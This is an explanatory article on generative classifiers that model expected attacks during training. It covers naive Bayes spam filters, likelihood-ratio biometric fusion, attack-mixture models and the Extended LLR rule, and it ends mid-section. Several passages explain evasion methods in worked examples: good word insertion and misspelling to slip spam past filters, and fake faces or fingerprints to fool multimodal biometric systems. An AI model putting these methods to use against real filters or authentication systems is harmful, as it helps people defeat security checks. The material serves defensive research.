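# Generative classifiers that model an expected attack during training, and the limits of learning from simulated attack data

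## What is a generative classifier, and how is it evaded?

A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes, such as emails into legitimate mail and spam, or fingerprint scans into the account holder's and other people's. A generative classifier builds a statistical model of each class and compares how probable a new item is under each model. Security systems use these classifiers against people who have a motive to disguise what they send, and a good disguise makes a malicious item more probable under the legitimate model than under the malicious one. Since about 2009, researchers have tried to anticipate the disguise by including a guess about it in the model of the malicious class before they see any real attacks. The method relies on elementary probability and an assumption about data that attackers violate.

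### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Let x stand for what the system measures about an item, its features: the words that occur in an email, say, or the similarity scores that a fingerprint matcher and a face matcher return. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an item with features x is malicious:

P(malicious | x) = p(x | malicious) P(malicious) / [p(x | malicious) P(malicious) + p(x | legitimate) P(legitimate)]

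Here P(malicious) is the prior, the share of malicious items in the whole stream, and p(x | malicious) is the likelihood, which measures how often malicious items look like x. Swapping the classes gives P(legitimate | x) with the same denominator, so dividing one by the other removes it:

P(legitimate | x) / P(malicious | x) = [p(x | legitimate) / p(x | malicious)] × [P(legitimate) / P(malicious)]

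The first bracket on the right is the likelihood ratio. The classifier accepts x as legitimate if this ratio is at least a threshold t and rejects it otherwise. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the right t is P(malicious) / P(legitimate), where both classes are equally probable given x. If blocking a good email is ten times as bad as delivering a spam message, t drops to a tenth of that. Fellner, Ulery and colleagues (2006) point out in *Studies of Biometric Fusion Appendix D Fusion by Logistic Regression* that priors and costs affect only the threshold, not the ratio. Papers on biometric fusion, which combines the scores of several matchers, abbreviate the rule to LLR whether or not they take a logarithm.

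### Naive Bayes

Estimating p(x | class) is hard when x has many parts. Thirty words, each present or absent, can combine in more than a billion ways, and no mail archive contains enough examples of each combination. Naive Bayes avoids this problem by assuming that the features are independent within each class, so that p(x | class) is the product of the individual word probabilities. For thirty words, the program then needs only thirty probabilities per class, which it estimates by counting the messages in that class that contain each word.

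Suppose a filter tracks three words, and half of all mail is spam.

| Word | Share of legitimate mail with the word | Share of spam with the word | Ratio if present | Ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| prize | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.125 | 1.58 |
| meeting | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8.00 | 0.63 |

A message contains "free" and "prize" but not "meeting". Its probability is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.003 under the legitimate model and 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.19 under the spam model. The likelihood ratio is about 0.016, which is also the product of the matching ratios from the table (0.20 × 0.125 × 0.63). This is far below the threshold of 1, so the filter blocks the message. By Bayes' rule, the probability of spam is 0.19 / 0.193, or 98%. In practice, programs add logarithms instead of multiplying, so the filter computes a sum with one term for each word.

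The independence assumption is false for real text, since "free" and "prize" tend to appear together. It is also false for fingerprints. Fellner and colleagues found correlations between 0.17 and 0.47 among the scores of one person's ten fingers. They add that when the dependence is mild, modeling it typically doesn't improve a classifier much.

### Generative and discriminative classifiers

Logistic regression is closely related to naive Bayes. Both add up one weight for each word, but they get those weights in different ways. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compares the two. It defines a generative classifier as one that models the joint distribution of features and labels and then applies Bayes' rule. A discriminative classifier models P(class | x) directly, or learns a map straight from features to labels. Logistic regression is discriminative. It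 adjusts its weights to separate the training examples as well as possible, without estimating how common "prize" is in spam.

A generative classifier can be more accurate than a discriminative one when there is little training data. The usual argument for discriminative classifiers, which Ng and Jordan take from the statistician Vladimir Vapnik, is that modelling whole classes is a harder problem than telling them apart. Ng and Jordan proved that with unlimited training data, logistic regression, which is discriminative, has an error no higher than that of naive Bayes, which is generative. But naive Bayes can get close to its own lowest error with far fewer examples. Under some conditions, the number it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, while logistic regression may need a number proportional to the number of features.

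According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), most predictive models are nevertheless discriminative, meaning that they learn only a boundary between classes. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reopens the comparison, reporting that generative classifiers did better than discriminative ones on all five benchmarks in which the test data differ from the training data. No attacker chose those differences to defeat the classifier, though, so the result is only indirectly encouraging for security.

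A generative classifier is useful to a designer who expects an attack because it models p(x | malicious) separately, and the designer can edit that distribution to include disguised items. Logistic regression learns only weights and has no such distribution to edit.

### Error rates and the Neyman-Pearson result

Biometric verification has the clearest terms for a classifier's errors. A person claims an identity and presents a finger or a face, and a matcher compares it with a stored template and returns a similarity score. The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of genuine users whom the system rejects. A zero-effort impostor presents their own finger or face under another person's name, and the false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of these impostors whom the system accepts. A more determined impostor presents a spoof, such as a moulded fingerprint or a photograph, and the spoof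 false acceptance rate (SFAR) is the share of these attempts that succeed. Some studies pool both kinds of impostor in a stated proportion and report a global false acceptance rate (GFAR). For a spam filter, FRR corresponds to the share of good mail it blocks, and FAR to the share of spam it delivers.

Raising the threshold lowers the FAR and raises the FRR. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of genuine users accepted against the FAR, with one point for each threshold. In the data of Fellner and colleagues, one face matcher accepted 72% of genuine pairs at a FAR of one in ten thousand, and one fingerprint matcher accepted 98% at the same FAR.

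In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that if the designer knows both distributions exactly, no test has fewer false rejections at a given false acceptance rate than a threshold on the likelihood ratio. Every value of x that the system accepts adds p(x | malicious) to the FAR and subtracts p(x | legitimate) from the FRR. To get the lowest FRR for a fixed FAR, the designer should therefore accept the values with the highest ratio p(x | legitimate) / p(x | malicious) first and continue in descending order until the FAR reaches its limit. This is equivalent to accepting every value whose likelihood ratio is above a threshold.

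Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues cited this optimality as one reason for studying the rule in *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems* (2011). Another was that earlier work had cast doubt on how well the rule holds up against spoofs. These reasons are compatible because the proof of optimality covers only the distributions used in the ratio.

### The assumption an attacker breaks

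Designers don't know those distributions exactly, so they have to estimate them from a sample. *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) separates the ways this can go wrong. The model may rest on a false assumption, such as independence, or the sample may be too small or unrepresentative. In either case, the classifier's distribution differs from the one that generated the training data. The data may also change between training and use, which is called distribution shift, and then even a perfect model of the training data describes the wrong population.

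Standard practice assumes that this shift does not occur. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) call this the stationarity assumption, meaning that the data a classifier meets in operation follow the same distribution as the data its designer collected. Under this assumption, p(x | class) is the same in training and testing for both classes, and so are the priors. Cross-validation, the usual way to estimate a classifier's error, tests the classifier on held-out portions of the collected data, so a good score does not show that it will perform well if the assumption fails.

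Ordinary data also drift, as people's correspondence changes over the years. An adversary is a worse problem because its changes depend on the classifier, as when spammers rewrite their messages in response to a filter. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) point out in *Adversarial Classification* that methods for handling drift do not allow for this dependence.

This kind of rewriting is an evasion attack. NIST distinguishes evasion attacks, which alter the items a classifier labels after it has been trained, from poisoning attacks, which interfere with its training. Evasion changes the malicious class but not the legitimate one.

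A spammer can get the blocked message from the earlier example delivered with one or two small changes. The first is to add the word "meeting", which is called good word insertion. This raises the likelihood ratio from 0.016 to 0.20 × 0.125 × 8 = 0.2. A filter with a threshold of 1 still blocks the message, but a filter with a threshold of 0.1, set for a user who minds losing legitimate mail ten times as much as receiving spam, now delivers it. The second change is to spell "prize" as "pr1ze", which is called bad word obfuscation. The filter then treats "prize" as absent, and the ratio rises to 0.20 × 1.58 × 8, or about 2.5. Both filters now deliver the message, although a reader can still see that it offers a free prize. The figures in the table are still correct for the training mail, but it is no longer true that 5% of the spam being sent contains "meeting".

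Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured how much evasion harms a naive Bayes spam filter, using a public collection of emails. Without an attack, the filter missed 19% of spam. After an attacker added a single good word to spam messages, it missed 50%, and its overall accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1%. The harm varied widely over the 100 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points in the share of missed spam. The share of good mail that the filter blocked did not change, as expected, since the attacker left good mail alone.

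Biometric thresholds fail in the same way. Suppose that the scores of zero-effort impostors follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of genuine users follow a bell curve of the same width with mean 5. A designer who wants a FAR of 0.1% sets the threshold at 3.09, which gives an FRR of 2.8%. An impostor with a mediocre fake finger, whose scores centre on 2.5, gets in 28% of the time, and one with a perfect replica gets in 97% of the time. The advertised FAR of 0.1% is still accurate, but only for zero-effort impostors.

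Akhtar and colleagues write this out for two matchers, with scores s₁ and s₂, of which the attacker spoofs the first. Let G be the region of score pairs that the system accepts. Then

FAR = ∫∫ p(s₁ | impostor) p(s₂ | impostor) ds₁ ds₂, over G

SFAR = ∫∫ p(s₁ | fake) p(s₂ | impostor) ds₁ ds₂, over G

(They call both FAR.) The designer uses the first integral to fix G in advance. The attacker then replaces one of the densities in that integral.

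### Where the idea of modelling the attack came from

*Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's 2018 history of the field, mentions earlier experiments that fooled sensors with fake fingerprints made of plastic-like materials, but dates the first real work on adversarial machine learning to the 2004 spam study by Dalvi and colleagues. That study treated filtering as a game between a spammer and a naive Bayes filter, in which each side has costs and responds to the other.

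In 2009, the biometrics researchers Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju published a simpler version of the idea in *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks*. They extended the likelihood ratio rule to allow for the possibility that an impostor has spoofed one of the traits. According to Akhtar and colleagues, the modified rule simulates the scores of spoofed traits in the training data, so the designer does not need to have seen a spoof.

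Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2011) introduced the general form in *Design of robust classifiers for adversarial environments*. They proposed a model of how data are distributed when an adversary is present, and derived from it a method for designing robust classifiers, focusing on generative ones. They tested the method on biometric identity verification and spam filtering.

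## How is an expected attack built into training?

A designer who expects disguised spam usually has a large archive of ordinary spam but few or no examples of the disguise. In 2011 Biggio and colleagues proposed splitting the malicious class into unmodified items, which the designer describes from the archive, and manipulated items, which the designer describes by assumption. In 2014 Biggio and colleagues restated the model in their work on security evaluation, where they used it to simulate attacks on existing classifiers. They noted that it can also help in designing more secure generative classifiers.

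### The attack variable

Let X stand for an item's features and Y for its class, legitimate (L) or malicious (M). The model adds a yes-or-no variable A, which is true if an adversary has manipulated the item. A is hidden, because an email doesn't arrive with a note on whether its sender rewrote it to get past the filter. The joint distribution of the three is

p(X, Y, A) = p(Y) p(A | Y) p(X | Y, A)

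The factors follow the order in which an item is generated. The item belongs to a class with probability p(Y), the class determines the probability that someone manipulates the item, and the class and the manipulation together determine the distribution of its features.

Biggio and colleagues ask the designer to first specify what the adversary wants, what it knows about the classifier and what it can change. For a rational adversary, these assumptions imply an attack strategy, which determines the factors. The effect of the attack on the share of malicious items gives p(Y), the fraction of each class that the adversary manipulates gives p(A | Y), and the changes it makes to the features give p(X | Y, A).

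The classifier can't see A, so it needs the distribution of features with both cases added together:

p(x | Y) = p(x | Y, A = true) p(A = true | Y) + p(x | Y, A = false) p(A = false | Y)

For items that nobody has manipulated, the stationarity assumption still holds, and the designer can estimate their distribution from the collected data in the usual way. Write π for p(A = true | M) and q(x) for p(x | M, A = true). The malicious class then becomes a mixture:

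p′(x | M) = (1 − π) p(x | M) + π q(x)

Here p(x | M) is the old malicious model, from data that the method treats as free of attacks. The attack prior π is the share of malicious items that the designer assumes attackers have manipulated, and the attack component q describes what those items look like. If the legitimate model stays the same, the classifier now applies its threshold to

Λ′ = p(x | L) / p′(x | M)

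instead of the old ratio Λ = p(x | L) / p(x | M). Turning the new ratio upside down makes its structure easier to see:

1/Λ′ = (1 − π)/Λ + π/Λ_q, where Λ_q = p(x | L) / q(x)

An item now has to look more like legitimate data than like either ordinary malicious data or an attack. Even a very high score on one comparison can't make up for a low score on the other, because Λ′ is never larger than Λ_q/π or Λ/(1 − π).

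Speaker verification has a similar structure. A system has to reject both other people's voices and synthetic copies of the right voice, and it combines one score for each task. Wang, Kinnunen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting and Improving Scoring Fusion for Spoofing-aware Speaker Verification*, found that a weighted sum of the two log-likelihood ratios leads to worse decisions than a non-linear combination. The equation above gives a reason to expect this, because the logarithm of Λ′ is not a weighted sum of the logarithms of Λ and Λ_q.

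### The attack prior is a setting

The attack prior π is the share of malicious items that are disguised. It is easily confused with P(M), the share of all items that are malicious. If half of all mail is spam and π is 0.3, then 15% of all mail is disguised spam. Raising π to 0.6 doubles that to 30%, but the total amount of spam stays the same.

A designer can estimate how common spam is from an archive, but there are no examples to count for an attack that hasn't happened yet, so the designer has to choose π. Setting π to 0 gives the ordinary classifier, and setting it to 1 gives one that models only attacks and ignores ordinary spam. Between these values, a higher π generally improves protection but reduces clean accuracy somewhat.

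Training and testing can use different values of π. In their spam and biometric examples, Biggio and colleagues set π to 0 in training and 1 in testing, which shows how a conventional classifier performs when every malicious item is an attack. To harden the classifier, a designer sets π above 0 in training too.

The Neyman-Pearson result also applies to the mixture, with p′(x | M) in place of p(x | M), and has the same limitation. *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2016) points out that a fusion rule built this way gives the best trade-off between false rejections and false acceptances only if real impostors follow the mixture that the designer assumed. This requires both π and q to be right.

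### Why the legitimate class stays the same

The method sets p(A = true | L) to zero, so p(x | L) remains what the designer estimated from real legitimate data. In the setting Dalvi and colleagues describe, the adversary manipulates data to make the classifier miss malicious items, and changing other people's legitimate mail would not help with that. Legitimate users also have little reason to disguise anything. Biggio and colleagues make this argument in their 2016 paper, where they consider it unlikely that genuine users would present a fake finger or face to get into their own accounts.

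This also means that if the assumed attack is wrong, the designer has to revise q and π, but the model of legitimate data is still sound.

Setting p(A = true | L) to zero assumes that the adversary only wants to get malicious items accepted, but some adversaries have other aims. Biggio and colleagues distinguish attacks with that aim from availability attacks, which deny legitimate users access to a service. To model an attack that altered legitimate items, the designer would make this probability positive and describe what the altered items look like. The designer can also represent ordinary drift by letting the distribution of unmanipulated items depend on time. All three worked examples in the 2014 paper, on spam, biometrics and network intrusion, keep p(A = true | L) at zero.

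### Three choices of attack component

The remaining decision is what to put in q, and it matters more than the choice of π.

The simplest option is to copy the legitimate distribution, so that q(x) = p(x | L). This models an attacker who imitates legitimate items perfectly, and it requires no new data because the designer already has an estimate of p(x | L). A designer can also copy the legitimate distribution for only some features and leave the rest as they are in ordinary malicious items. The rule of Rodrigues and colleagues treats an impostor who has spoofed one trait this way.

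A designer with no specific knowledge of the attacks can instead make q uniform, giving every possible x the same probability u. Biggio and colleagues report that they made this choice in earlier work for a broad class of security applications. It makes sense only if the features have a bounded range. For example, three words, each present or absent, have eight combinations, so u is 1/8. Designers often rescale matching scores to run from 0 to 1. With a uniform q, the classifier can accept x only if p(x | L) is at least tπu, where t is the threshold, so it rejects anything sufficiently rare among legitimate items. The ordinary ratio can be high even for rare items. An item that appears once in a million legitimate messages and once in a billion spam messages has a ratio of 1,000, although there is little evidence for either estimate.

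The most specific option is to simulate the attack. The designer takes real malicious items, changes them as an attacker would, and uses the results as samples from q. If P(x → x′) is the probability that an attacker who starts with x turns it into x′, then

q(x′) = Σ p(x | M) P(x → x′), summed over all the originals x that could lead to x′

If the designer assumes one fixed change for each item, P is always 0 or 1. A designer who is unsure what the attacker will do can spread the probability over several changes. The 2018 paper *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach* builds a sum of this kind from the defender's beliefs about the attacker's choice. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, also start from such beliefs, and simulate the attacks during training so that the classifier needs less computation in operation.

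A list of simulated items must be converted into a density before a generative classifier can use it. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (2021) notes that if both distributions in a ratio are raw samples, the ratio is infinite or zero wherever only one sample has a point. Naive Bayes avoids this by reducing the list to word frequencies, and fusion rules avoid it by fitting a smooth curve to the scores.

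The three-word filter from the previous section shows how much the choice matters. Suppose that π is 0.5 and that, in the simulated attack, every spammer who disguises a message adds "meeting" and misspells "prize" but leaves "free" unchanged. The table gives the likelihood ratio for four kinds of message.

| Tracked words in the message | No attack component | Copy of legitimate mail | Uniform | Simulated attack |
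|---|---|---|---|---|
| free, prize (the original spam) | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.032 |
| free, meeting (the same spam, disguised) | 2.53 | 1.43 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| meeting | 22.8 | 1.92 | 4.89 | 1.33 |
| none of the three | 1.80 | 1.29 | 2.50 | 3.60 |

With a threshold of 1, the ordinary filter delivers the disguised spam. The uniform and simulated components both bring it below the threshold, and the last two kinds of message still get through. With either component, however, the filter also sends the 3.8% of legitimate mail that contains "free" and "meeting" but not "prize" to the spam folder. The copy of legitimate mail changes every ratio but none of the ordinary filter's decisions.

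### Generating a training set

Some designers can write down a formula for q. Others have only a program that produces attacks. Biggio and colleagues give an algorithm that handles both cases. It requires the number n of items wanted, the probabilities p(Y) and p(A | Y), and, for each combination of class and attack status, either a formula for the features or a pool of example items. It starts with an empty set and then repeats four steps n times:

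1. Draw a class y from p(Y).
2. Draw an attack status a from p(A | Y = y).
3. Draw features x from p(X | Y = y, A = a), using the formula if there is one. Otherwise pick an item at random from the matching pool, and leave it in the pool so that it can come up again.
4. Add x to the set with the label y.

The algorithm discards the value of a after the third step, so disguised and ordinary spam have the same label. If n = 10,000, half of the messages are spam, and π = 0.3, the set contains about 5,000 legitimate messages, 3,500 ordinary spam messages and 1,500 disguised ones.

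The designer fills the two unmanipulated pools with the legitimate and malicious items from the collected data, leaves the pool of manipulated legitimate items empty, and fills the last pool by simulating the attack. If the simulation makes one fixed change to each malicious item, this pool can hold at most one distinct attack per malicious item. If the simulation can produce any number of attacks, the designer doesn't need this pool and can generate each attack during the third step. In some poisoning attacks, the attacker adds items to the training data one at a time, choosing each based on what is already there, so the algorithm has to generate all the unmanipulated items first and then the attacks in sequence.

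In their spam example, Biggio and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows the weight of every word in a linear filter. The attacker goes through the words from the largest absolute weight to the smallest, stopping after a fixed number of changes. If a word counts towards legitimate mail and is missing, the attacker adds it. If it counts towards spam and is present, the attacker obfuscates it. This is the strongest attack possible within that limit, and the program can apply it to the list of features without rewriting any emails.

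They used these samples to test logistic regression and a support vector machine, another discriminative classifier, each with four vocabularies ranging from 1,000 to 20,000 words. They trained the filters on 10,000 emails and tested them on the next 10,000. All eight filters did about equally well on untouched mail. Under attack, their performance declined at very different rates, and all of them let every spam message through once the attacker could change somewhere between 30 and 50 words. Logistic regression with 20,000 words resisted the attack best, but a designer relying on ordinary cross-validation would have had no reason to prefer it.

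### Training a discriminative classifier on the same samples

A discriminative classifier has no p(x | M) to edit, but it can learn from the labelled examples that the algorithm produces. Biggio and colleagues (2016) describe a version for biometric scores. For each impostor in the training data, the designer randomly chooses which matchers, if any, the impostor attacks, and replaces those matchers' scores with draws from the assumed distribution of fake scores. A support vector machine or a neural network can train on the result without any change to its learning method. Although the approach is simple, Biggio and colleagues found that designers of secure fusion rules had rarely considered it.

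With enough data, the two routes produce similar classifiers. A sufficiently flexible discriminative classifier trained on the modified set learns the probability that an item is legitimate under the mixture, which depends on x only through Λ′. The choice of q therefore matters as much for a neural network as for naive Bayes. When data are limited, the two routes can produce different classifiers, because a fitted density and a fitted boundary make different errors.

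Training is more complicated if the simulated attack depends on the classifier, as it does when the attacker knows every weight. The designer computes the attack against the current classifier, but training on the results changes the weights. The samples then show the best attack on the old classifier rather than the new one.

### A perfect disguise leaves the order unchanged

It is no accident that the copy of legitimate mail made no difference to the filter's decisions in the table. If q(x) = p(x | L) in every feature, then Λ_q is 1 for every item, and the equation for the new ratio becomes

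1/Λ′ = (1 − π)/Λ + π, or equivalently Λ′ = Λ / [(1 − π) + πΛ]

For any π below 1, the reciprocal of the new ratio is the reciprocal of the old one, multiplied by a positive constant and shifted by another. If one item had a higher ratio than a second item before, it still does. The classifier can only draw its line at a different place in the same ranking, and the designer could have done that by moving the threshold of the old classifier. An old threshold of γ corresponds to a new threshold of

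λ = γ / [(1 − π) + πγ]

and if γ is 1, λ is 1 as well, whatever the value of π. This is why the filter in the table, which has a threshold of 1, made the same decisions as before.

Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues proved a more general version of this result in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013). They wanted to tell neutrons from gamma rays in a radiation detector, but couldn't get a pure sample of either, so some training examples in each class belonged to the other. The algebra is the same because adding perfectly disguised spam to the training data amounts to adding legitimate messages labeled as spam. They show that the clean and contaminated ratios have the same ROC curve as long as the two shares of wrong labels add up to less than one. Under certain conditions, those shares can be estimated from data, but this requires a contaminated sample, which a designer doesn't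 have before the first attack.

If the designer keeps the old threshold and it isn't 1, the decisions change, sometimes in an unwelcome direction, because copying the legitimate distribution moves every ratio towards 1. For the earlier filter with a threshold of 0.1, setting π = 0.5 raises a message's ratio from 0.07 to 0.13, so the hardened filter delivers a message that the ordinary one blocked. This is the right decision if the assumption holds, because half of the spam now imitates legitimate mail, and a message that still looks like ordinary spam is more likely than before to be legitimate.

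Λ′ can never exceed 1/π. If three quarters of all mail is spam and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the right threshold is 3. With π = 0.5, Λ′ never exceeds 2, so the filter blocks everything. This result also follows from the assumption, which implies that perfectly disguised spam outnumbers legitimate mail by three to two.

No threshold solves the problem, because the classifier accepts a perfect disguise exactly as often as it accepts legitimate items. In the earlier example with bell curves, it therefore accepted perfect replicas 97% of the time. To cut that rate to 10%, the designer would have to reject 90% of genuine users.

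### Where the method gains

The ranking does change if attackers can disguise some features but not others. Suppose that an item has two features that are independent within each class, with ratios r₁ and r₂, so that Λ = r₁r₂. The attacker can make the first feature look perfectly legitimate but has no control over the second. The attack component then combines the legitimate distribution of the first feature with the malicious distribution of the second, and the new ratio is

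Λ′ = r₁r₂ / [(1 − π) + πr₁]

As r₁ grows, this levels off at r₂/π. The first feature can help an item only up to that limit, and beyond it the decision depends on the second feature, which the attacker couldn't change.

An item with r₁ = 1,000 and r₂ = 0.1 has an old ratio of 100, while an item with r₁ = 5 and r₂ = 5 has an old ratio of 25. The ordinary classifier therefore ranks the first item higher, and no threshold on the old ratio could accept the second and reject the first. With π = 0.5, the ratios drop to 0.2 and 8.3, so a classifier with a threshold of 1 accepts only the second item. A partially disguised item matches one feature very well and the other poorly, while legitimate items tend to match both reasonably well.

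Usually the designer doesn't know which feature the attacker will go for. Biggio and colleagues allow for this by giving each kind of manipulation its own yes-or-no variable, and the distribution of these variables can express that some manipulations tend to occur together. For two features, let π₁ and π₂ be the shares of malicious items with only the first or only the second feature disguised, π₁₂ the share with both disguised, and π₀ the share with neither. If each disguise is perfect, then

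1/Λ′ = π₀/(r₁r₂) + π₁/r₂ + π₂/r₁ + π₁₂

The term π₁/r₂ is large for items whose second feature looks malicious, however good the first one is, and π₂/r₁ is large in the same way with the features exchanged. These two terms reorder the items. The last term is the same for every item, so increasing it to account for attackers with complete control over the features does not improve the ranking.

A designer might try to avoid guessing q by preparing for the worst possible q. Robust statistics has had a method for this since 1965, when Peter Huber worked out the best test for cases where a fixed share of each class may come from any distribution. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that there is a least favourable pair among the distributions this allows, and that the best test is the likelihood ratio test for that pair. The ratio for that pair is the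 original likelihood ratio, clipped to stay between a lower and an upper limit.

If only the malicious class is uncertain, Huber's formulas, as set out in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets*, reduce to a cap on the ratio of legitimate to malicious likelihood. The worst-case attacker puts its items where they look most legitimate, so the test treats all items above the cap as equally convincing. Below the cap, the order is unchanged. Preparing for every conceivable attack therefore improves the ranking no more than copying the legitimate distribution does. To improve the ranking, the designer has to know something about what attackers can't do, such as which features they can't change.

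## How does this work when biometric scores are combined?

Suppose a bank checks a customer's face and fingerprint. The face matcher returns a score s₁ and the fingerprint matcher returns a score s₂. A fusion rule combines the two scores into a single number, and the system accepts the customer if that number reaches a threshold.

The simplest fusion rules add or multiply the scores, but matchers can use very different scales. Akhtar (2012), in *Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks*, combined a face matcher that scores from 0 to 1 with a fingerprint matcher that scores from 0 to 990. Adding these directly would make the face score almost irrelevant. The likelihood ratio avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the scale. *Likelihood Ratio-Based Biometric Score Fusion* (2008) presented a general framework based on this ratio, which can also handle correlated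 scores and samples of varying quality. In experiments on three databases, the framework performed consistently well compared with commonly used fusion methods.

Studies of spoofing mostly use a simpler version, the plain LLR rule. They assume that the two scores are independent within each class, and fit separate distributions to each matcher's genuine and impostor scores, often Gamma distributions, which can have a long right tail. The fused score is then the product Λ₁Λ₂, where Λ₁ and Λ₂ are the likelihood ratios for the face and fingerprint scores. (These are the r₁ and r₂ of the previous section, renamed because r has another meaning below.)

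### One perfect fake against the plain rule

An impostor may not have to fake both traits to fool a system that combines them, because a high enough ratio for one trait can make up for a poor ratio for the other in the product Λ₁Λ₂. Many designers believed that a second trait would also protect a system against spoofs because an impostor would have to fake both. According to Akhtar, they based this belief on intuition, without theory or experiments.

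In 2014 Biggio and colleagues measured the effect on a set of scores that NIST had published for 517 people. For each matcher, each person has one genuine score and 516 impostor scores from comparisons with everyone else. They fitted the plain rule to 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. To simulate a perfect fake, they replaced an impostor's score for one trait with a genuine score from the test data and left the other score unchanged. This avoids the need to make fake fingers, but it assumes that a fake scores as well as the real trait.

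At a threshold where the system accepted 90% of genuine users and had a FAR of 0.1%, an impostor got in about 10% of the time with a perfect fake face and about 70% of the time with a perfect fake fingerprint. These figures are rough because the test data held only about a hundred genuine scores per matcher, but an increase from 0.1% to 70% is far too large to be a sampling error.

According to Akhtar and colleagues, a fake fingerprint does more damage than a fake face because, in the NIST data, the face scores of genuine users and impostors overlap more than their fingerprint scores do. The fingerprint matcher still catches most attempts with a fake face, but when the fingerprint is faked, the system depends on the weaker face matcher.

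For example, suppose that scores on both matchers follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Impostors average 0 on both, while genuine users average 2 on the face and 4 on the fingerprint. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then 2s₁ + 4s₂ − 10, so a point on the fingerprint counts twice as much as a point on the face. For a FAR of 0.1%, the sum 2s₁ + 4s₂ has to reach 13.8. Genuine users average 20 and ordinary impostors average 0. A perfect fake face raises an impostor's average to 4, and a perfect fake fingerprint raises it to 16, which is above the threshold. The system accepts 92% of genuine users, 1.4% of impostors with a fake face and 69% of those with a fake fingerprint. The plain rule gives the most weight to the matcher that best separates genuine users from ordinary impostors, so an attacker who can fake that trait gains the most.

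The fake doesn't need to be perfect to be accepted. In their 2011 experiments, Akhtar and colleagues simulated weaker fakes by shifting the mean and standard deviation of the impostor scores part of the way towards the genuine values. They fitted and tested the rule on the same NIST scores so that errors in estimating the distributions would not affect the result. In one of their four pairings of matchers, with a FAR of 1%, shifting the fingerprint scores by just over 15% made the system accept more than half of the spoofing impostors. Fake faces raised the acceptance rate more slowly, but it still passed 10% in all four pairings once the fakes were good enough.

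### The Extended LLR

The rule that Rodrigues and colleagues proposed in 2009 is known as the Extended LLR. Its derivation appears in a Portuguese conference paper, *Uma Nova Abordagem Robusta de Fusão Biométrica* (Ling, Rodrigues and Lee, 2009).

The model separates trying to spoof a matcher from succeeding. An impostor attempts some kind of spoof with probability r, and a genuine user never does. With a face matcher and a fingerprint matcher, the impostor fakes the face, the fingerprint or both, each with probability r/3. An attempt fails against the face matcher with probability c₁ and against the fingerprint matcher with probability c₂, independently of each other. Ling and colleagues call these probabilities the matchers' security levels.

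The rule then assumes that a fake either succeeds completely, and gets scores with the same distribution as a genuine user's, or fails completely, and gets scores like those of an ordinary impostor.

An impostor can get a genuine-looking face score and an ordinary fingerprint score by faking only the face and succeeding, which has probability (r/3)(1 − c₁), or by faking both and succeeding only with the face, which has probability (r/3)(1 − c₁)c₂. The total probability is (r/3)(1 − c₁)(1 + c₂). The same reasoning gives the other three weights. The last column shows the weights for the settings in the 2009 experiments (r = 0.01, c₁ = 0.3 for the face and c₂ = 0.7 for the fingerprint).

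| Successful fakes | Weight | Formula | Value in 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face only | π₁ | (r/3)(1 − c₁)(1 + c₂) | 0.40% |
| Fingerprint only | π₂ | (r/3)(1 + c₁)(1 − c₂) | 0.13% |
| Both | π₁₂ | (r/3)(1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) | 0.07% |
| Neither | π₀ | 1 − r + (r/3)(c₁ + c₂ + c₁c₂) | 99.40% |

Writing G for genuine and I for an impostor who fakes nothing, the new impostor model is

p′(s₁, s₂ | impostor) = π₀ p(s₁ | I) p(s₂ | I) + π₁ p(s₁ | G) p(s₂ | I) + π₂ p(s₁ | I) p(s₂ | G) + π₁₂ p(s₁ | G) p(s₂ | G)

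and dividing it by the genuine model, p(s₁ | G) p(s₂ | G), gives the four-term formula from the previous section:

1/Λ′ = π₀/(Λ₁Λ₂) + π₁/Λ₂ + π₂/Λ₁ + π₁₂

In 2016, Biggio and colleagues showed that the separate variables for attempts and successes make no difference to the final rule, because r, c₁ and c₂ affect it only through the four weights. If r is 0, or if both security levels are 1, all the weight falls on π₀ and the rule reduces to the plain LLR.

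A designer can also choose the weights directly, which allows some combinations that r, c₁ and c₂ cannot produce. For example, a designer may expect impostors to fake one trait or the other but never both. In the 2009 formulas, π₁₂ is zero only if r is 0 or one matcher is impossible to spoof, and either condition also rules out at least one of the single-trait attacks. Biggio and colleagues therefore set the weights by hand for their 2016 experiments: 1/2 for no fake, 1/4 for a fake face, 1/4 for a fake fingerprint and 0 for both.

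### How the new rule reorders claims

Those hand-set weights can serve as an example. An impostor presents an excellent fake face and their own finger, and gets a ratio of 1,000 for the face and 0.05 for the fingerprint. A genuine user has two fair readings, each with a ratio of 6.

| Claim | Face ratio | Fingerprint ratio | Plain LLR | Extended LLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor with a fake face | 1,000 | 0.05 | 50 | 0.20 |
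| Genuine user | 6 | 6 | 36 | 10.3 |

The plain rule ranks the impostor higher, so any threshold that lets the genuine user in also lets the impostor in.

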